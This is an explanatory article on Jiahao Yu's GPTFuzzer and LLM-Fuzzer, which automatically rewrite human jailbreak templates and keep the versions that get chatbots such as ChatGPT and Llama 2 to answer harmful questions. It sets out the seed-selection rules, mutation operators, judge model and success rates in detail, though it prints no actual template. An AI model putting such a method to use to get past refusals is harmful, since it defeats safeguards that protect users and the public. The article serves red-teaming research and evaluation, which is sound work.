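# Jiahao Yu and GPTFuzzer: automated fuzzing to test the safeguards of language models

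## Jiahao Yu, chatbot safeguards and software fuzzing

GPTFuzzer is a program for testing the safeguards of chatbots. It starts from texts that people have written to make a language model answer harmful questions, rewrites them automatically, tries each new version on a chatbot, and keeps the versions that work. Jiahao Yu, a computer security researcher, led the work while he was a doctoral student at Northwestern University in Illinois. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, gave two main reasons for automating the process. Writing such texts by hand takes skill and time, so there are few of them, while the number of models that need testing keeps growing. The texts can also stop working when developers update their models. The method comes from fuzzing, an older practice in software testing in which a computer feeds a program many altered inputs and checks for failures. Yu, Lin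 and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, presented a peer-reviewed successor at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security.

### Career

Yu received his bachelor's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2021 and began a doctorate in computer science at Northwestern that September. His adviser there, Xinyu Xing, is a co-author of both fuzzing papers. Yu's CV lists several research internships. During the first, at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, he worked on attacks against a malware detector. The internship that led to GPTFuzzer was in the summer of 2023 at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, where he worked on automatic testing of language models under Xingwei Lin. Yu did part of the GPTFuzzer work there, and Lin became the paper's second author.

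Yu is now an assistant professor of computer engineering at NYU Abu Dhabi and heads its Secure Reasoning Lab, according to the university's *Jiahao Yu* page. The move is fairly recent, as his own site, *Jiahao Yu's Page*, still lists him as a doctoral candidate looking for a faculty job, and its latest news dates from October 2025. The publications listed there also cover prompt injection, program repair and methods for explaining the decisions of trained agents.

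Yu was also a member of Team 42-b3yond-6ug in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software with no human help. Xing and his colleague Yan Chen led the team, which won $2 million in the 2024 semifinal and a place among the seven finalists, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems*. It came sixth in the final, with 105 points to the winner's 393. According to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), the team had the second-highest score for demonstrating flaws, but its score for repairs was very low because of a bug in the software that submitted them. To demonstrate flaws, its system relied mostly on conventional fuzzing and used language models only for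 supporting jobs, such as writing test inputs.

### Safety training and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Developers first train it on huge collections of writing, which inevitably contain material they do not want a chatbot to pass on. Later, safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, all of which Yu's team attacked in its 2023 experiments, developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the well-rated kind more likely. Some developers also put protections around the model. Yu and colleagues mention classifiers that filter candidate responses before the user sees them, and separate models that detect undesired content.

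A model trained this way tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, so it may fail to refuse requests that look different. It has no code that checks requests against a list of forbidden subjects. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, often by putting the request in a story or giving the model a character to play.

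Many jailbreaks have two parts: a question, which asks for the specific harmful information the attacker wants, and a jailbreak template, which is the surrounding text with a blank where any harmful question can go. A model that refuses the bare question may answer it inside a good template. Separating the two is useful to testers because they can reuse a template with many questions. For instance, 77 templates and 100 questions make 7,700 prompts, and a tester can then rate each template by the share of questions it gets the model to answer. Some jailbreaks can't be cleanly divided this way and suit only the question they were written for.

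Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which gets around refusals that the model's maker trained into it. A prompt injection is input that makes a model disregard the instructions of the developer who built an application on it and follow the attacker's instead. For example, a company that uses a language model as a shopping assistant gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. An attacker who gets the assistant to recite those instructions or recommend a rival shop has carried out a prompt injection, even though safety training would not teach a model to withhold either answer. The attacker need not be the user, because the injected text can be in a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf.

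A single text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, and researchers in 2023 did not always distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues call prompt injection a separate kind of attack, but they cite several studies of it as earlier work on hand-written jailbreaks.

### Why hand-written templates wear out

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. For chatbots in 2023 this was largely manual work. Experts wrote templates, put harmful questions into them, and recorded which ones got an answer. Developers could then train the next version of the model on the successful attacks. As Yu and colleagues point out, the red team then needs new templates for every upgraded model it evaluates. Old templates reveal less about the new version the more they helped developers improve it.

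Yu's team gave a small demonstration of this with a hand-written template that had got the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to answer a harmful question. The June version refused the same prompt, and OpenAI's release notes had announced better refusal behavior. When the researchers added text in front of the template and changed nothing else, the prompt worked on both versions.

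A natural reading is that the update had made the model resistant to something about that particular wording, and that fairly shallow changes were enough to get clear of it. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so this is a guess. It is also a single template. But Yu and colleagues ran a broader comparison as well, with 77 hand-written templates and 100 harmful questions on both versions:

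| | March version | June version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Templates that worked on a given question, on average | 51.55 of 77 | 22.38 of 77 |
| Questions that at least one template got answered | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Success rate of the best single template | 100% | 99% |

The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points from the older version to the newer one. Nine templates did better on the newer version, most of them only slightly.

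The first row supports the claim that updates make templates less effective. Over three months, more than half of the templates that had worked on the average question stopped working on it. The other two rows limit the claim, because every question still had at least one template that worked, and an attacker who knew the best template could get nearly every question answered. Attackers therefore did not need a fuzzer to get past GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. The stronger argument for automation is that testers have to keep examining new versions and cannot count on their best template still working after the next update.

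### Fuzzing from random characters to AFL

Fuzzing began in the late 1980s at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line put stray characters into the commands, as expected, but surprisingly these characters crashed ordinary system programs. Barton Miller assigned the problem as a project in his graduate class in the fall of 1988, and a journal published the study in 1990.

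The team wrote a program named fuzz that produced streams of random characters, in some tests 100,000 at a time. They fed these streams to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of the UNIX operating system. On each version where the team tested a full set, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or appeared to loop forever.

The test was easy to run because it used a crude definition of failure. A program failed if it crashed or hung, and otherwise passed, even if its output was nonsense. Testers call whatever makes this decision an oracle. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* explains that such a simple oracle lets the process run almost entirely by machine and makes results comparable across systems. A script can check for a crash or hang regardless of what the program is for. This is black-box testing, which uses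 only a system's inputs and outputs and needs no access to its code or, for a language model, its weights (the numbers set by training). The old technique still finds bugs. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter from a Wisconsin course, reports that a 2020 repeat without modern refinements crashed 12% of the utilities tested on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

Random characters seldom get far into a program, though. Software that expects an image will reject almost any random string at the first check, and the code behind that check never runs. Zalewski (2013), in *american fuzzy lop*, describes a fuzzer that gets further by altering valid inputs and by tracking which parts of the program each one reaches. The tool, usually known as AFL, is the model for GPTFuzzer, and its loop goes roughly like this:

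1. The tester supplies seeds, which are sample inputs of the kind the program expects. For an image viewer these might be a few small pictures.
2. AFL selects a seed from its queue.
3. It mutates the seed, making many altered copies.
4. It executes the program on each copy.
5. It collects feedback. Markers that AFL has inserted into the program record each jump from one piece of code to another. If a copy causes a jump that no earlier input caused, AFL adds that copy to the queue as a new seed, and the loop starts again.

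Inputs that crash or hang the program go into separate folders for someone to examine.

The Wisconsin tool lacked the fifth step, which lets AFL build on inputs that have not exposed any bug. A picture that gets past one more check becomes a seed for further pictures, some of which may get past the next check. Code coverage is how much of a program the inputs have exercised. Testers class AFL as grey-box because it uses some knowledge of the program's interior but does not analyze it in full. White-box fuzzing goes further and uses the source code to work out which inputs to try.

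### What has no counterpart in a chatbot

Much of this loop carries over to language models. The seeds become jailbreak templates, and execution means sending a prompt and waiting for the reply. For mutation, GPTFuzzer has a language model rewrite the templates, because random character changes would soon turn them into gibberish. The feedback is the hardest part to adapt.

When a chatbot gives instructions for a crime, the software does not crash, and it handles the reply like any other output. Code coverage is no help either. Outside testers cannot measure it on commercial chatbots, because the companies keep the models on their own servers and testers see only the replies. Even with access to the weights, coverage would be of little use, because a typical language model runs through much the same arithmetic whatever the subject, so there are few unvisited branches to count.

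Software testers had met a milder form of this problem before. In his guide, Zalewski recommends fuzzing for errors that do not cause crashes by adding a check that makes the program crash when one occurs. For example, if two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input, the tester can have the program abort. This works because the program can compare the two results exactly. A chatbot's reply is harder to check because whether it is harmful depends on what it means, and a reply may open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway.

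GPTFuzzer therefore relies on a judge model, a classifier that labels each response as a jailbreak or not. *LLM-Fuzzer* calls this model the oracle, a term from software testing. The judge's verdict determines both whether a test has succeeded and which new inputs are kept as seeds, while AFL uses separate signals for these, crashes for the first and coverage for the second. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, it inflates the measured success rate and also fills the seed pool with templates that do not work, which the fuzzer then uses to generate more.

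A failed attempt also provides less information than it does in software fuzzing. AFL can detect when one unsuccessful input got deeper into the program than another. In GPTFuzzer, the judge gives the same result for any two templates that meet refusals on every question, even if a small change would have made one of them work. A search that began with random text, as the Wisconsin one did, could run for a very long time without a success to build on. GPTFuzzer instead begins with templates that people have already written and shared online.

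## How GPTFuzzer rewrites and tests templates

GPTFuzzer chooses a template from its seed pool, has a language model rewrite it, and puts a harmful question in the blank. It sends the resulting prompt to the target model, which is the chatbot under test, and the judge model labels the response. If the response is a jailbreak, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool, where it can be rewritten again. Otherwise, GPTFuzzer discards it. The cycle repeats until a template meets the tester's goal or GPTFuzzer reaches its query budget, the maximum number of prompts it may send to the target.

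Yu and colleagues ran this loop in two modes. In single-question mode, each new template takes one query, and the run ends at the first success. In multi-question mode, GPTFuzzer tries each new template on 100 questions, with one query per question, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows 500 new templates. The template's reward is the share of questions it gets answered, and GPTFuzzer adds the template to the pool if the reward is above zero.

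### The starting templates

The 77 human-written templates in the starting pool come from a collection by Yi Liu and other researchers. Yu's team chose templates that accept any question without manual changes, which ruled out those that break a question into pieces and spread them through the text. Each template also had to get its answer in a single exchange. Some originally asked the model to confirm that it understood the rules before asking the question, so the team merged the two steps into one message. This lets every template be tested in one exchange, but the team acknowledged that the extra turn may help the model follow the instructions. Some merged templates may therefore be weaker than the versions people were using.

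The choice of seeds also limits what the fuzzer can find. Yu and colleagues concede that the new templates often share wording and structure with the old ones, so the method is unlikely to discover a new kind of attack. The loop leaves the question unchanged, so a filter that looks for keywords in it could still block the prompt.

### Choosing a seed

The simplest rule is to choose a template at random. Round-robin, which Yu's team modeled on AFL, goes through the pool in order. Both rules use every template about equally often, which wastes queries when most templates are weak. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, for instance, 47 of the 77 original templates failed on all 100 questions.

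The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, uses the results so far. It is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value, such as slot machines with different odds. Each template gets a score, and GPTFuzzer picks the highest:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N/(n + 1))

Here r̄ is the average reward the template has earned as a seed, N is the number of rounds so far, and n is the number of times GPTFuzzer has already chosen this template. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favors templates that have earned high rewards, and the second favors templates that have rarely been chosen.

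Suppose c is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. A template that has been selected 24 times, with an average reward of 0.6, scores 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90. A template that has been selected three times without success scores 0 + 0.76 = 0.76, so GPTFuzzer selects the first one again. A template that had never been selected would score 1.52 and be chosen over both.

UCB tends to settle on one family of templates. An early success raises a template's r̄, so it keeps being selected, and its successful offspring enter the pool. Each new template starts with n = 0 and therefore a large second term, so it is soon selected too. As the family grows, templates outside it get less and less of the budget. When Yu's team drew the family trees from their runs, the UCB tree was extremely lopsided, while random and round-robin selection produced fairly even ones. As a result, a better template elsewhere in the pool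 may go unused, and the templates the tester finds will resemble one another.

### MCTS-Explore

Yu's team designed MCTS-Explore to keep UCB's efficiency without the narrowing. The rule is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Software testers had already adapted tree search to fuzzing. *Alphuzz* (Zhao et al., 2022), for example, treTS seed choice as a search through a tree that records which earlier input each new one came from.

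GPTFuzzer builds a similar tree. The 77 originals sit directly below an empty root, and each successful rewrite sits below the template it came from. To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a leaf, a template with no children. The score has the same form as in UCB, except that N counts visits to the parent. Each template is therefore compared only with its siblings, so an original with 49 descendants has one entry at the top level instead of 50 in a shared pool.

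Ordinary tree search chooses only leaves, so once a template has produced a successful rewrite, the search can never choose it again, however good it is. The search can also keep going deeper down a single branch. MCTS-Explore makes a change to address each problem.

GPTFuzzer can stop its descent early so that it also selects templates that already have offspring. At each template on the way down, the descent stops with probability p, and if it does, that template becomes the seed. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu and colleagues set p to 0.1. If a leaf has three templates above it, a descent toward it reaches the leaf about 73% of the time and stops at one of the three the other 27%.

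To discourage long branches, MCTS-Explore reduces the reward for a success according to its depth:

adjusted reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The path runs from the root to the chosen seed, and its length counts both ends. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, the penalty α is 0.1 per unit of path length, and β, the minimum adjusted reward for a success, is 0.2. Failures count as zero. Suppose a rewrite gets 60 of 100 questions answered, so its reward is 0.6. If its seed was a direct offspring of one of the originals, the path length is 3 and the adjusted reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. At path length 5, subtracting the penalty would leave 0.1, so the adjusted reward is raised to the minimum of 0.2. The program then averages the adjusted reward into the record of every template on the path. Successes on a long branch therefore raise the scores of the templates above them by less, and the search turns to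 other branches sooner.

The minimum makes the feedback rather coarse. Even when the seed is one of the originals, with a path length of 2, every reward from 0.01 to 0.4 becomes 0.2. A rewrite that works on one question in 100 adds as much to its family's score as one that works on 40. Against a resistant target, where most successes are weak, the feedback therefore does little to help the search distinguish between them.

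Some other versions of the tool work differently. PandaGuard's third-party adaptation, documented in *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with depth but never falls below 0.2, which preserves the difference between weak and strong templates. Azure's documentation for PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, lists the same default values for α, β and p as *LLM-Fuzzer*. The exact values seem not to matter much, since Yu and colleagues found fairly stable performance with α from 0.1 to 0.5, β from 0 to 0.5 and p from 0.1 to 0.3.

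These selection methods make a difference only in multi-question mode. In single-question mode, every reward is zero until the success that ends the run, and failed rewrites never enter the pool. The scores then depend only on how often each template has been chosen, so both UCB and MCTS-Explore effectively take the templates in rotation. Yu's team allowed 500 queries per question, so GPTFuzzer rewrites each of the 77 original templates at most six or seven times, and the attempt fails if none of those rewrites works.

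### Rewriting the template

After choosing a seed, GPTFuzzer applies one of five mutation operators, each a fixed kind of rewriting:

- Generate produces a new template in a similar style but with different content, such as another story.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds text at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences and keeps the overall meaning.
- Rephrase rewords every sentence and keeps the meaning.

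Yu and colleagues use generate and crossover mainly to add variety to the pool, and the other three to refine existing templates. Shorten also helps when a template might exceed the target's input limit.

GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite templates, which keeps the text readable and adds variety. The team had ChatGPT sample its words at random instead of always choosing the most probable one, so the same operator can turn the same seed into many different templates.

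The model that rewrites the templates has to follow instructions well, so in 2023 Yu's team tested five models. They applied each operator five times to five random templates and graded the results by hand from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exactly as requested). ChatGPT's averages ranged from 1.63 for crossover to 2.73 for shorten. GPT-4 did slightly better on most operators but took 15.3 minutes to ChatGPT's 5.7, so the team chose ChatGPT. They also tried a sixth operator that inserted new material in the middle of a template. GPT-4 averaged 1.96 on it, but no other model got above 0.23, so expand only adds text at the front.

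### Judging the response

Before building a judge, Yu's team defined what counts as a jailbreak by sorting responses into four grades. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it plays the character the template assigned but withholds the harmful content. In partial compliance, it gives the content with warnings or disapproval. In full compliance, it gives the content without reservations. Only the two kinds of compliance count as jailbreaks.

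The team then put 100 questions into each of the 77 templates, sent the prompts to ChatGPT, and labelled all 7,700 responses by hand. According to *LLM-Fuzzer*, the labelling took four researchers about three days, and they voted on unclear cases. If they divided the work evenly, each person labelled about 640 responses a day. In the README for their code, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong, partly because reading so much potentially toxic text was stressful.

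With these labels they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is well suited to classifying text. The result is small by current standards, with 355 million parameters according to Hugging Face's *hubert233/GPTFuzz* page. The researchers trained it on the responses to 80 of the questions and tested it on the 1,540 responses to the other 20. They compared it with a list of typical refusal phrases, OpenAI's moderation service, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 with written instructions for labelling:

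| Judge | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time for 1,540 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword rules | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI moderation | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

The true positive rate is the share of real jailbreaks that a judge detects, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. These rates imply that roughly 35% of the test responses were jailbreaks. A judge that never flagged anything would be about 65% accurate, and the moderation service does barely better. Yu and colleagues suggest that the service misses jailbreaks because a plan for a crime can be worded politely, with nothing toxic in any single sentence. The keyword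 rules probably fail on partially compliant responses because the warnings in them also contain listed words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

At the rates in the table, RoBERTa would judge the 50,000 responses of a full run in about 20 minutes, and GPT-4 in about 47 hours. RoBERTa's lead in accuracy is less certain than its lead in speed. It was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same people who labelled the test set, so it could have learned their habits in borderline cases. GPT-4 had only the instructions, and Yu and colleagues accept that better ones might have improved its score.

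The test was also fairly easy because the classifier had already seen the 77 templates, though not the questions, and every response came from ChatGPT. During fuzzing, the judge has to handle new templates and often a different target model. According to the README, the judge generalizes to other questions but works poorly on some of them and in other languages. *JailbreakEval* (2024), which presents a toolkit for comparing judges, reports that this one was 71% accurate on one outside dataset and 82% on another, but detected only 57% and 59% of the jailbreaks in them. A fuzzer with such a judge would discard many templates that had worked.

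False positives can let templates that don't work into the pool. The entry rule makes this more likely, because in multi-question mode a template gets in if just one of its 100 responses is flagged. If the judge misclassified each refusal with an independent probability of 2.7%, a template that never worked would still enter the pool about 94% of the time, and β would give its family a reward of 0.2. The real figure is probably much lower, because flat refusals are easy to recognize and the errors are likely to cluster on ambiguous replies. Still, some templates must have entered the pool by mistake.

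Newer judges still make mistakes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge tested, JADES, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

### Which parts make a difference

Both fuzzing papers include ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Both tested the same small Llama 2 model, with 50,000 queries per run. The questions in *LLM-Fuzzer* were harder, because Yu's team chose 100 that none of the original templates could get answered. The results below give the top-1 success rate first, then the top-5 rate. Top-1 is the share of questions answered harmfully with the best single template, and top-5 is the share answered harmfully with at least one of the best five.

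| Seed selection | GPTFuzzer, top-1 / top-5 | LLM-Fuzzer, top-1 / top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34.3% / 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% / 59% | 29.2% / 56.6% |
| Ordinary tree search | not tested | 50.2% / 78.4% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 53.8% / 81.7% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 57.8% / 85.0% |

Most of the gain came from using past results to choose templates. UCB beat random selection by about 18 to 20 percentage points on the top-1 rate, and MCTS-Explore added another four or five. Ordinary tree search did worse than UCB, so MCTS-Explore's improvement over UCB came from early stopping and the adjusted reward, not from the tree by itself.

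The four-point lead over UCB is probably real, but it isn't far above what chance could produce. Yu and colleagues ran each *LLM-Fuzzer* experiment five times, and the full version's top-1 rate had a standard deviation of 2.99 points. They give no spread for the altered versions. If it was similar, two averages of five runs would often differ by about two points by chance. The GPTFuzzer test gave the same order, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

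For the mutation operators, the two papers used opposite designs. The GPTFuzzer test allowed only one operator at a time, and the *LLM-Fuzzer* test removed one and left the other four:

| Operator | Only this one (GPTFuzzer), top-1 / top-5 | All but this one (LLM-Fuzzer), top-1 / top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossover | 47% / 72% | 52.4% / 79.2% |
| Expand | 39% / 65% | 51.4% / 80.0% |
| Generate | 37% / 55% | 54.4% / 82.3% |
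| Rephrase | 32% / 59% | 55.6% / 83.8% |
| Shorten | 23% / 49% | 55.3% / 83.0% |
| All five operators | 60% / 87% | 57.8% / 85.0% |

Only the leave-one-out test can show whether an operator that does well alone is unnecessary because the others can replace it. Crossover and expand perform best in both designs. Removing either one causes a drop of five or six points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Each also accounts for about a quarter of the templates generated across the GPTFuzzer experiments. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to longer templates, but did not test this separately.

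The evidence that shorten and rephrase help is much weaker. Shorten alone reached a top-1 rate of 23%, barely above the 20% of the best human-written template. Removing shorten from the full set of operators lowered the rate by 2.5 points and removing rephrase lowered it by 2.2, both less than the standard deviation between runs. Yu and colleagues take these drops as evidence that both operators still help, but with differences this small and only five runs, GPTFuzzer might do just as well without either.

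## What the fuzzers found about safety-trained chatbots, and how others have tested the method

### Results on ChatGPT, Vicuna and Llama 2

On the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the best of the 77 human-written templates already had a 99% success rate, which left fuzzing almost no room for improvement. The best template did equally well on Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's output. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the small Llama 2 model from the ablations, was far more resistant. The best template there reached 20%, the best five together reached 47%, and none of the 77 worked on 46 of the questions. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's extensive safety training.

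Most of the 2023 experiments therefore attack Llama 2. The team ran single-question mode on the 46 resistant questions and multi-question mode on all 100, and repeated both with different sets of starting templates:

| Starting templates | Resistant questions answered | Average queries | Top-1 rate, all 100 questions | Top-5 rate, all 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
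| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |
| Human-written templates, no fuzzing | 0 of 46 | – | 20% | 47% |

Good starting templates made a large difference in single-question mode but little in multi-question mode. Yu and colleagues attribute this to multi-question mode's larger budget. Another reason is probably that only multi-question mode can build on partial successes. Oddly, leaving out the templates that had never worked lowered the top-1 rate from 60% to 47%. The paper gives a single figure for each set, with no spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether that drop is real.

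The paper's abstract claims success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even with poor starting templates. For Llama 2, this is the top-5 rate of 93%, which allows an attacker five tries at each question. The best single template (top-1) reached 53%. For ChatGPT, GPTFuzzer started from three templates that had failed on every question and produced a single template that worked on all 100. On Vicuna, where only one template had failed completely, the fuzzer started from that one alone and reached a top-1 rate of about 40% and a top-5 rate above 65%.

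All these multi-question rates are probably a little high. The team chose the best of about 500 new templates based on their results on 100 questions, then reported the results on those same questions, so a template that happened to suit them had an advantage.

### Trying the templates on other models

The transfer experiment avoids that problem by using new questions, and also tests models the fuzzer had never attacked. Yu's team ran GPTFuzzer against ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together for 80,000 queries, enough for about 266 new templates. A template entered the pool only if it got at least one answer from each of the three models. The team then tried the five best templates with another 100 questions.

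The top-5 rate was about 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2 and 95% or 96% on Google's PaLM 2 (the paper gives both figures). It was 61% on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and above 60% on GPT-4. It was around 80% on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model. The paper's introduction gives the figures for Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Bard without identifying them as top-5 rates.

Human-written templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, which uses a model's weights to compute strings of text that weaken its refusals. The team also tested Masterkey, which has a language model rewrite a successful template. Its results were close to those of the human-written templates, and its top-5 rate on the Llama 2 models was below 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that rewriting does little without feedback from the target. That seems right, although GPTFuzzer also had far more attempts,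 since its five templates were the best of a few hundred, while Masterkey's were simply five rewrites.

### The stricter test in LLM-Fuzzer

The 2023 results on ChatGPT proved little about fuzzing, because human-written templates already worked on it. For *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu and colleagues used the harder question set from the ablations. With those questions, all 77 human-written templates failed on both Llama 2 and a newer version of GPT-3.5.

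With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer got GPT-3.5 to answer an average of 96.85 questions and Llama 2 to answer 90. Whole-number counts from five runs cannot average 96.85, and the paper does not explain the figure. The fuzzer used about 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5 and about 345 on Llama 2. At OpenAI's token prices, the average cost per question was 4.8 cents for GPT-3.5 and 6.2 cents for Llama 2.

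In multi-question mode, GPT-3.5 answered 89% of the questions with the best single template and 93% with the best five. Llama 2 answered 58% and 85%, almost the same as in 2023, even though human-written templates had already worked on 54 of the 100 questions in the earlier set. So a question on which every old template fails isn't necessarily much harder for a good new one. The comparison is loose, because the team had also switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 for rewriting.

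Transfer was more uneven this time. The team used 150,000 queries on the same three kinds of model and rewarded a template only if it worked on all three. On 100 new questions, the top-5 rate exceeded 80% for Claude 1, PaLM 2, the larger Llama 2 models and several other open models. That list does not include GPT-4, Claude 2 or Google's small Gemma models. The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, Google's newest model at the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had red-teamed it heavily, which is plausible but untested. They did not run the fuzzer against Gemini itself, so it is unclear how well templates developed for it would have worked.

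### How much the judge's errors could explain

All of these rates depend on the judge model, which wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless responses in its own test. Such errors matter especially in single-question mode, where the search stops at the first response the judge flags. If each refusal had the same 2.7% chance of being wrongly flagged, a false alarm would end the search after about 37 queries on average. Nearly every question would count as a success within 500 queries, even if the target never gave a harmful answer.

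The run with the worst starting templates rules this out for Llama 2. On 25 of the 46 questions, the fuzzer used all 500 queries and the judge flagged nothing. At a 2.7% error rate, the chance of no false alarms in 500 queries is about one in a million, and the 25 questions together would have produced about 340. The actual rate on Llama 2's refusals must have been far lower.

The same run used at least 16,500 queries and recorded 21 successes. Even if all 21 were false alarms, which the counts alone can't rule out, the judge's false alarm rate was at most about 0.13%, or one in 790.

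The run with the best five templates is more reassuring, because it used the same target and judge but succeeded about once every 22 queries, roughly 35 times as often. If the judge had only been misreading plain refusals at random, the rate would have been much the same whichever templates the fuzzer started from, so the better templates must have changed what Llama 2 wrote. They could still have produced more borderline replies, such as partial refusals, some of which the judge may have misread. Yu and colleagues found misclassified responses and note that these were usually hard for people to label too. Neither paper gives the number of recorded successes that were real. Any jailbreaks the judge missed would make the recorded success rates too low.

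### Adoption and outside tests

Other groups have since built GPTFuzzer into their own tools, including PyRIT, the toolkit that Microsoft (2024) released openly. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.promptgen.FuzzerGenerator* page, PyRIT's fuzzer is based on the 2023 paper. By default, it replaces the RoBERTa judge with a chat model that scores each response on a scale, and a score of 0.8 or more counts as a success. Microsoft's newer guide, *Prompt Generators*, lists the fuzzer as optional, with the note "It can be slow, so it is included here for reference." In the guide's worked example, the scoring model accepts a response as a jailbreak even though it describes the response as lacking detailed specifics, so a different judge might have rejected it.

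*PandaGuard* (2025) describes a framework with 19 built-in attacks, including GPTFuzzer, and 12 defenses. Its benchmark covers 49 models.

Goel, Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services adopted the approach because it produces many attack prompts, but they found the original too expensive. In *TURBOFUZZLLM* (2025), they compared GPTFuzzer with their own faster version on 200 questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Both tools used the same judge and the same model for rewriting, and each had 4,000 queries, or 20 per question. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer got 28% of the questions answered and the Amazon tool got 98%. GPTFuzzer's rate was 58% on GPT-4 Turbo and 100% on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B. The two perfect scores are independent evidence that the method works, since the judge was not the one Yu's team built.

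The 28% is partly a result of the small query budget. Trying one template on 200 questions uses 200 queries, so 4,000 queries allow only 20 full trials, fewer than the number of starting templates. Goel and colleagues dropped questions once answered, which allowed somewhat more trials. With 20,000 queries, GPTFuzzer reached 69% on GPT-4o. When the researchers switched off their own tool's rule for abandoning weak templates early, its rate fell from 98% to 31%, so much of its lead came from wasting fewer queries.

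GPTFuzzer's success against Llama 2 also depends on how many queries it is allowed. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) tested GPTFuzzer on 50 questions, and it succeeded on 8 with up to 50 queries per question and on 15 with up to 100. Yu's team had allowed 500.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks on nine models and included a control that is missing from most such comparisons, namely the success rate with no attack at all. They used 160 questions in 16 categories, allowed up to 50 rewrites per question, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses:

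| Target model | Question alone | With GPTFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 85% |
| Vicuna | 52% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 79% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 25% |

GPTFuzzer raised the success rate a great deal on four models and by ten points on Llama 2. It made almost no difference on GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and on the two newest Llama models it did worse than asking the questions directly. Chu and colleagues infer that strongly trained models have learned to refuse the jailbreak text itself, so adding a template can make them refuse a question they would otherwise have answered.

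The high rates for questions asked directly come largely from mild categories, such as political campaigning, adult content and impersonation. Models answered over 80% of the questions in these categories, compared with 3% of those about illegal activities. An average over all 160 questions can therefore conceal a gain on the dangerous ones if the rate on the mild ones falls. GPTFuzzer may be more useful against Llama 3 than the table suggests, but this test gives little reason to expect the rates of 90% and above reported in Yu's papers.

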